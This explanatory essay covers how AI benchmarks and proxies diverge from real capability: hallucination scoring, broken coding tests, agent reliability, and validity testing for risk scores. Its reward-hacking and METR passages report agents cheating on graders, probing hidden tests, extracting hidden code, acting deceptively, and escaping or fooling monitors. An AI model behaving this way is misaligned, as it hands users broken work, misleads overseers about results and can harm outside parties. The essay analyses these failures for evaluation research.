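Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Without a penalty, the guessing model wins by 70 points to 60. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it loses by 40 to 60, because 30 of its answers are wrong. A developer who uses the unpenalised score to choose between them will pick the model that gives users more wrong answers.

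Kalai and colleagues want widely used benchmarks to include such penalties and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. They argue that adding separate hallucination tests would do less, because most of the scores developers compete on would still reward guessing. Giving a model access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score when the search finds nothing. Others have proposed changing the reward during training, as the title of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) suggests.

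The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not test how much their proposal would reduce hallucination. The proposal also works only if a model's confidence is roughly accurate. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 90% confident should answer. If answers given with that confidence are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 0.6 points on average. Models trained only to predict the next word often have fairly accurate confidence, but later training can make it less accurate.

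### When reward hacking becomes dangerous

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task. Kwa and colleagues mention a program that was trained to play a boat-racing video game and got a high score without finishing the course. In a game, this is only a functionality failure. An AI agent that can run commands and use the internet may do real damage while maximising its score.

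Hard tasks make reward hacking more likely to spread during training. Suppose an agent solves a hard programming problem in 1% of attempts and passes the automated check without solving it in another 2%. Two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are then hacks, and training makes such hacks more common. If the agent solves an easier problem in 60% of attempts and still hacks the check in 2%, hacks make up only about 3% of the rewarded attempts.

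Gao and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for models that could actively manipulate the proxy, which their own models could not do. Agents have since become much more capable. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The deceptive behaviour fits the idea that training on imperfect checks teaches agents to cheat, but it doesn't prove that such training was the cause.

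*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigation, the efforts of the AI agents involved centred on the system that scored their work. An agent that fakes a result leaves its user with work that doesn't function, and if it also breaks into another organisation's computers, it endangers people who never chose to use it.

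Better training signals would reduce the incentive to exploit the proxy, but developers also need ways to catch it. METR found that monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

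## Do benchmark scores show that AI agents work reliably?

Companies that build AI agents usually report the share of tasks an agent completes on a benchmark. A rising share is good evidence that agents can do more tasks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that an agent would complete the same task again or that anyone could use the result without reworking it. A benchmark score is a proxy for useful work, and researchers have measured several of the gaps between the two.

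### How researchers build benchmarks

Many language-model benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure the intended ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

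About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with others meant to measure something similar. Desai and colleagues later made this comparison for safety benchmarks.

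"Measuring What Matters", a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks, and one passes 62 while the other passes 57. If the agents were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time, so a company that picks the first agent for its higher score may not get a better one.

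The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam. Because the exam forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on them and still fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

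Most papers the review covered had one main reviewer, and when two experts judged the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. And a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never published evidence of its validity.

### What broken tests do to a coding score

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before people fixed it, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. An automated grader then runs tests that the agent can't see, and the agent passes only if its patch passes all of them.

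OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

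Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. In one case, the description covered a single fault, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. An agent that wrote correct code for every problem but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so some of the solutions marked as failures may have been correct.

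Contamination, where a model has already seen the answers, raises scores. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. Tests with hidden requirements therefore favour models that have already seen the answer.

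OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject good code. But the audit left out the problems o3 passed, where tests that accept bad code would mostly be found.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Human engineers, five for each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). This time the faults included tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass.

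The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks, in eight months. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Loose tests can explain up to about 69 of these passes, since engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model passed at least 36 others despite a different kind of fault, whether by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering it or finding it somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

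At least part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was still real. Even if the best model passed all 249 broken tasks and none of those passes should count, it solved 338 of the 482 sound tasks, or 70%. The earlier score of 23.3% represents only 170 tasks, including any broken ones.

### Would anyone merge the code?

Code that passes good tests may still be unfit for use because it is hard to read, ignores a project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR (2026) had four *maintainers*, the people who decide which patches to merge into an open-source project, review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

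To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

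Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor code quality. They judged that others failed to fix the fault or broke another part of the software, even though these patches had passed the tests. METR found similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The gap measures how much work remained after one attempt, and METR does not call it a limit on what the models can do. Human developers usually revise a patch after getting comments on it, but these agents had no chance to. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old.

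METR also checked whether the grader rejected acceptable work. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where this had happened. OpenAI's 59.4% is not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose especially difficult problems and asked whether their tests could reject a correct patch, while METR looked at particular patches, many of which were probably wrong. With only 27 problems, the true rate in METR's review could be as high as about 19%. Still, for the agents METR studied, the score overstated usefulness far more than it understated it.

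### One success, or eight in a row

All these scores are averages, and an average can hide how dependable an agent is. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

P(all succeed) = p^k

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 90% success rate has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Someone searching for a mathematical proof may need only one success, because a program can weed out the invalid proofs. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs every attempt to succeed.

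Attempts at the same task are often not independent. The table compares two invented agents that each score 90% on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Agent | Average score | Tasks it passes at least once in eight attempts | Tasks it passes eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of attempts at every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always passes 90 tasks and always fails the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

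A company could identify the ten tasks that the agent in the bottom row fails and assign them to its staff, but the other agent may fail any task on any day. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between the two agents.

### Measuring reliability separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve measures, in four groups, to assess reliability separately from average success. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

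| Group | What it covers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Low outcome consistency for all models |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Mostly high for tool failures and formats, but uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence is more accurate on average, but doesn't always separate successes from failures |
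| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations by recent models |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set randomness to zero on every model that allowed it, so agents may vary even more in ordinary use. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and, after each agent finished, asked how confident it was.

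Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Oddly, many agents coped well when a tool broke but did worse when a request was merely phrased differently.

The finding of small gains depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p̂, and calculate

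(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The overall score is the average over all tasks. If an old model always failed a task and a new one passes it in half of its attempts, the new model is more useful, yet consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

This may explain part of the slow progress, as agents go from never solving harder tasks to sometimes solving them. It may also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to large models having more ways to solve a problem. Still, an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 0.4% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. For someone who needs dependable work, that is hardly better than an agent that always fails, so the measure does reflect something important.

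The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where the most serious violations have a severity of 1. An agent that broke the rules disastrously in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, which looks excellent. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged the violations, which adds errors of its own.

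Faulty tests also distort these measures. An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' confidence looked much more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set. An agent that is confident in a correct solution appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

This evidence is limited because the researchers used only two benchmarks and tried only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the grader and the software environment. It also argues that agents that keep memories or act on outside systems need further tests for "recoverability" and "governability". For example, repeating a task five times in a simulation can't show whether a company could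 restore a database that an agent had deleted.

One objection to this approach is that a capable enough agent would automatically be reliable, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

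### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's *50% time horizon* is perhaps the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. It is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. It does not measure how long the agent can work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test set of over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

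In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Errors in single tasks are unlikely to account for growth this fast. But the individual values depend on the tasks. When METR introduced a new task set and new testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Few people would call an agent reliable if it failed half the time, and the tasks it can complete at higher success rates are much shorter. Suppose an agent's odds of success on a task of length t are h/t, where h is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) on 4-hour tasks, and 99% of the time (99 to 1) on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real success rates may fall faster or more slowly than in this example. Measuring a 99%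 horizon would also require an almost flawless set of tasks, because if 2% of the tests rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

The measure becomes hard to interpret when agents cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, but counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered none of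 its estimates reliable.

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are cheats and 30 are failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if the evaluator excludes them.

The 40% is the most useful figure for a buyer, because it is the share of attempts in which the agent did the job as asked. But it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The 70% only measures how often the agent passes the grader. The 57% would be an accurate estimate of the agent's ability if it cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but as the previous section explained, training may reward cheating more on hard ones.

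### More code, but few more releases

People can still use an unreliable agent if they check its work. Suppose a task takes a person d minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, using the agent saves time when

c + (1 − p) × d < d

which simplifies to c < p × d. For an hour-long task and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, checking has to take less than 54 minutes. This assumes that the check catches every mistake and that a failed attempt does no damage. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the limit is 30 minutes, and reading unfamiliar code can easily take that long.

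A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on their own. Demirer, Musolff and Yang describe the slowdown as a 19% drop in productivity, and also cite studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's own study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), is much larger and covers newer tools. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to them. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

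| What they counted | Level after adopting all three, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers using these tools produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, which are a closer measure of what users receive.

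Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, since somebody still has to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, let A be the amount of AI output and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and weighted equally. The finished output is then

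(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, finished output rises by 21% when A doubles, and by only 26% even if A grows without limit. On this account, better code-writing alone will add little until agents can also do some of the reviewing or write code that needs less review.

The study was not randomised, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found that the effects grew around major model launches, which supports the view that AI caused at least some of the increase.

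A release isn't necessarily useful either, so they also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now attracts very few users.

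The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a program that saves an accounts department a day a month, because it would never appear in an app store.

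## How can a proxy be tested against the claim it supports?

App stores publish ratings and download counts, so Demirer and colleagues could check whether anybody used the extra software. Developers of medical and legal tools rarely have such a convenient second measure, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence. Simple checks can support a modest claim, such as that a score tracks illness more closely than spending, but the claim that patients do better when a hospital uses the tool needs far stronger evidence, usually a randomised trial.

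### Writing down the construct

Developers have to define a construct before they can test whether a proxy matches it. In *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) start with a fill-in-the-blank sentence saying that we want to measure the amount of some concept in certain outputs from a certain population. They then divide unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that should not affect who gets it, and the factors that may. In the triage example from the first section, the benefit is seeing a doctor sooner, which should depend on danger to life and not on the patient's income.

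In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) also recommend writing down what the construct should, in theory, correlate with, predict and be distinct from, and how stable it should be. Committing to a definition early matters more now that a language model can easily produce dozens of versions of a measure. Dell and Rambachan cite a 2026 study by Bauman and colleagues, who repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies and found that they could make almost any result statistically significant by rewording the instructions to the model. Even state-of-the-art models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

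Coston and colleagues want validity discussed before an organisation decides to build a tool. They criticise checklists of steps to complete before release, because these are written on the assumption that the release will go ahead.

### Comparing several proxies

A court might find that a risk score works equally well for two groups whether it counts re-arrests or missed hearings. Liu and colleagues regard this kind of agreement as evidence of validity, since the result doesn't depend on one record. But proxies can also agree because they share an error. Suppose two records of illness both depend on how often people see a doctor:

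Y₁ = Y* + C + E₁

Y₂ = Y* + C + E₂

Here C is the shared error, E₁ and E₂ are separate errors, and all the terms are independent. If Y* and C each have a variance of 1 and the separate errors each have a variance of 0.5, then

corr(Y₁, Y₂) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

corr(Y₁, Y*) = 1 / √2.5 ≈ 0.63

If the two records' errors were just as large but entirely separate, each record would still correlate at 0.63 with the truth, but they would correlate at only 0.4 with each other. The shared error doubles their agreement without making either record more accurate. Dell and Rambachan warn that measures produced by AI are prone to this because the underlying models have similar designs and training data.

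### Coston's test for the wrong target

A developer can also compare how well a model predicts what it should predict with how well it predicts what it should not. Coston has turned this comparison into a statistical test of discriminant validity that does not require observing the intended outcome. The test uses one or more *permissible proxies*, which are recorded outcomes that reasonably stand in for the intended one, and an *impermissible proxy*, which may be a protected trait such as race or a different condition. For example, chronic pain could be the impermissible proxy for a depression diagnosis tool that might be detecting pain instead.

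A valid model may still predict the impermissible proxy to some extent. If people with chronic pain are more often depressed, even a perfect test for depression will pick out many people in pain. Coston therefore asks only that the model predict every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one.

Her main example is a model for law school admissions. The permissible proxies are above-median first-year grades, above-median final grades and passing the bar exam. One impermissible proxy is race, recorded as white or non-white. The test has four steps.

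1. Calibrate the score s separately for each outcome, by fitting A and B in the formula 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)) on students set aside for this purpose. This turns one score into four probabilities. Without this step, a score of 0.5 would be a poor forecast of race simply because most of the students are white.
2. For each student and outcome, calculate the log loss, which is −log(probability the forecast gave to what turned out to be true).
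3. Rank each student's four losses from lowest to highest, and average the ranks for race. With M permissible proxies, the average would be (M + 2)/2 if race were no easier or harder to predict than the rest. Here that is 2.5.
4. Shuffle the four losses among the outcomes within each student, and repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles in which race's average rank is at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

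A small p-value means that race is harder to predict than the permissible proxies, so the model passes. With a single permissible proxy, Coston instead applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between the two losses. Failing to pass is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. A model can also pass without fully meeting the definition. If race had the third-lowest loss for every student, the model would pass even though it predicted race better than one of the permissible proxies.

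Coston's first model predicted first-year grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. It passed for gender, which had the highest of the four losses for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which had the lowest loss for 91%.

She also tried *adversarial training*, in which the developer trains a second model to predict a student's race from the first model's internal data and penalises the first model when the second predicts correctly. The table compares the original scores with those of the model trained to hide race.

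| Outcome | Correlation, original | Correlation, after fairness training | AUC, original | AUC, after fairness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.392 | 0.099 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| First-year grades | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Final grades | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bar exam | 0.295 | 0.137 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

After fairness training, the model still did not pass the test for race, with a p-value close to 1, even though its score had the lowest correlation with race of the four. Looking only at correlations could therefore give the false impression that the repair had worked. Coston attributes the result to information about race that remains in the scores and that calibration recovers.

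### When almost everyone belongs to one group

There is another possible explanation. In this sample, 93% of students are white. A forecast that gives every student a 93% chance of being white uses no information about them, yet its average log loss is only

−(0.93 × log 0.93 + 0.07 × log 0.07) ≈ 0.25

A forecast that gives every student a 50% chance of above-median grades has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Even if a score contained no information about race, the calibrated forecast of race would have a loss of 0.07 for a white student, so race starts with a large advantage. To do better on that student's grades, the model would have to give a probability of more than 93% to the correct half of the class.

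Coston argues that calibrating each outcome separately removes such differences in base rates. Calibration removes one of them, the mismatch between a score that averages about 0.5 and a trait that 93% of students share. But it also builds each outcome's base rate into its forecast, so a forecast of a very common or very rare outcome has a low loss even if the score is useless.

Coston's own results suggest that this matters. In a version of the test that compares race only with grades, the average loss for grades was 0.50 higher than for race. Constant forecasts alone would produce a gap of 0.44. When she repeated the test with squared error instead of log loss, the gap was 0.19, compared with 0.185 for constant forecasts. She also found that race had the lowest loss for 91% of students. If every forecast were constant, that share would be 93%, as long as fewer than 93% of students passed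 the bar exam.

The clearest evidence comes from an appendix on family income. About 8% of applicants were in the top income category. The score barely predicted which applicants these were, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for grades, yet the model failed the test for income. For 92% of students, its loss was lower for income than for grades, and 92% is also the share who were not in the top category. Coston checked the procedure by treating final grades as impermissible and first-year grades as permissible, and the model failed, as it should. But about half the students are above the median on both, so this check could not reveal a problem with base rates.

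The paper therefore doesn't answer the objection. Coston's concern about the original model is still justified, because the AUC doesn't depend on how many students are white, and it was far higher for race than for any permissible proxy. The test provides much less evidence about the model with fairness training, because that model could have failed even if it retained no information about race. Its AUC for race was slightly higher than for grades and slightly lower than for the bar exam, which is a reason for concern but not a clear failure.

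False passes are also possible, and they are more worrying because Coston designed the test to limit them. Suppose a model is meant to detect a disease that affects 2% of patients, and sex is the impermissible proxy. A constant forecast of the disease has a loss of about 0.1, so a score that revealed nothing about the disease could match that loss. If the same score identified patients' sex correctly 90% of the time, its loss for sex would be about 0.33, and it would pass because its loss for the disease was lower. Dividing each loss by the loss of a constant forecast for the same outcome might fix this, though Coston does not test it. A score with no information about an outcome would then get about 1, however common the outcome is.

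### Reoffending, and the limits of the test

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, to see whether they do more than pick out young defendants. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years. The p-value for being under 25 was close to 1, so the scores did not pass. Base rates may also have contributed to this result. Among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores, 68% were re-arrested, but only 31% were under 25.

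For race, the p-value was 0.0255. Running two tests gives two chances of a false pass, so Coston used a correction that required the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025. The scores narrowly missed that threshold. An appendix table lists the same comparison as a pass with a p-value near zero, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This result is too fragile to support a conclusion either way.

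She acknowledges several limits. A model could pass because it predicts re-arrest better than race, even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The COMPAS data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the scores for them too. Law school grades depend partly on which school a student attended. She also warns against adjusting a model until it passes.

### Checking a sample against a better measure

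Some constructs are costly to measure but not impossible. A panel of senior doctors could read a patient's full file and judge how urgent the case had been, though not for every patient. Dell and Rambachan recommend a *validation sample*, a set of cases for which researchers have both the cheap measure and the careful one. If the sample is random, it shows how far the cheap measure is off and allows a correction:

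corrected average = average of Y for everyone + average of (careful measure − Y) in the sample

Suppose 10% of 20,000 patients are marked urgent in the records. In a random sample of 500, 9% are marked urgent, but the doctors judge 13% to have been urgent. The records undercount the sample by 4 percentage points, so the corrected figure for all patients is 10% + 4% = 14%. The sample must include patients not marked urgent, since otherwise the doctors would never see the missed cases. It must also include enough people from each group. If only 25 of the 500 are over ninety and the doctors judge five of them urgent, the true share in that age group could plausibly be from about 7% to 41%.

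The careful measure can also be wrong. Dell and Rambachan prefer it because it follows a stated rule that others can inspect and dispute, not because people judge better than models. Some constructs, such as crimes that nobody detects, have no careful measure. Liu and colleagues distinguish these from health needs, which researchers could measure with enough money.

### Varying the assumptions

When researchers can't observe the true outcome, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how wrong the proxy would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Suppose that, among defendants whom a risk score labels high-risk, 24% in group A and 16% in group B are re-arrested. If police catch a share *a* of reoffenders in A and a share *b* in B, and arrest nobody else, the true rates of reoffending are 0.24/*a* and 0.16/*b*. Group A's rate is higher unless police are at least 1.5 times as likely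 to catch its reoffenders. Critics and defenders of the score can then argue about whether such a difference in policing is plausible.

The analysis supports a claim that is conditional on a stated range of assumptions. Dell and Rambachan stress that it isn't validation, because it never compares the proxy with an explicit standard. If the researchers don't think to vary one of the sources of error that Guerdan and colleagues describe, the analysis can miss it.

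### Testing elsewhere, then testing silently

External validation tests a finished model on people from another place or time. It supports a claim about performance there, which testing on the developer's own held-back records cannot do. This kind of test exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model. Many American cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to decide who most needed housing. Liu and colleagues report that after evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, the questionnaire's developer announced that cities should phase it out.

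A model can also go out of date where it was developed. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that don't account for recent reforms. If a court starts a service that helps defendants get to their hearings, a score based on older records will overestimate how many fail to appear.

These tests usually use stored data. In a *silent trial*, a model instead runs on live cases in its intended setting, but its outputs are hidden so that they don't affect anyone's care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

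*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system for running models inside electronic medical records, and gives two faults that a silent trial can uncover. One is a broken connection to the data. The other is a training set that excludes patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. For example, a developer might leave out everyone who went home within four hours, but a live triage tool has to score patients on arrival, before anyone knows which of them will go home that soon.

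People's reactions to a tool's outputs can be tested only once they see them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a language-model tool that shows alerts to clinicians at Penda, a primary care provider. When it went live, observers found that slow systems often delayed its feedback, a problem that tests before deployment had not revealed. Penda also changed the tool's thresholds in response to clinicians' comments, so that clinicians would not tire of its alerts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) says that a successful silent trial is not enough reason to switch a tool on. It recommends a live study in which clinicians keep control, with acceptance criteria set in advance and a way to withdraw the tool.

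### Why accurate prediction does not establish benefit

Every method so far tests what a score measures or predicts. Liu and colleagues use two parables to explain why that may not be enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the effect of an umbrella is known and carrying one doesn't change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it, and a forecast of how ill the patient will become gives only one of those two outcomes.

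As with the pneumonia patients, the people at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most from help. Suppose 100 jobseekers each have an 80% chance of long-term unemployment, which a course would cut to 78%. Another 100 each have a 50% chance, which the course would cut to 35%. If the course has 100 places, giving them to the people at highest risk prevents two cases on average, while giving them to the others prevents 15. More accurate risk predictions wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that each person's risk is known exactly.

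An American programme requires some people on unemployment benefit to attend employment services. Officials scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits, and sent those with the highest scores to the services. The model in Black and colleagues (2003), which Liu and colleagues discuss, predicted this duration better than earlier models in other states. But the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

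Risk alone can be enough to decide who should get help if the help works for nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues give the example of outreach in Los Angeles that offers cash to people at risk of becoming homeless. If the money is very effective, finding the people at risk is most of the problem. There can also be moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would benefit more. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk.

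Targeting may also be the wrong thing to improve. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Perdomo, which finds that when places are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than ranking people better. In Wisconsin, information about schools and districts was as useful as individual risk scores for targeting dropout prevention, and an observational study suggested that the state's warning system had little or no effect on students' success.

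### A trial with and without the tool

To find out whether a tool improves decisions, an organisation can provide it in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others. Researchers did this with a pretrial risk score for defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. They calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly chosen ones. According to Liu and colleagues, seeing the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, and defendants' outcomes were much the same. Judges were more lenient towards women when they saw the score, but its effect did not differ significantly by race. Testing the score's accuracy could not have revealed these results, because its accuracy doesn't depend on whether a judge reads it.

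In a six-year randomised trial, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. The result supports the whole programme, including the advice, but not necessarily its predictions on their own.

A trial can be more informative if the tool also runs silently for the control group. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and ran the tool in the background for those without it. Researchers could then compare cases in which the tool raised an alert with cases in which it would have raised one if the clinician had been using it.

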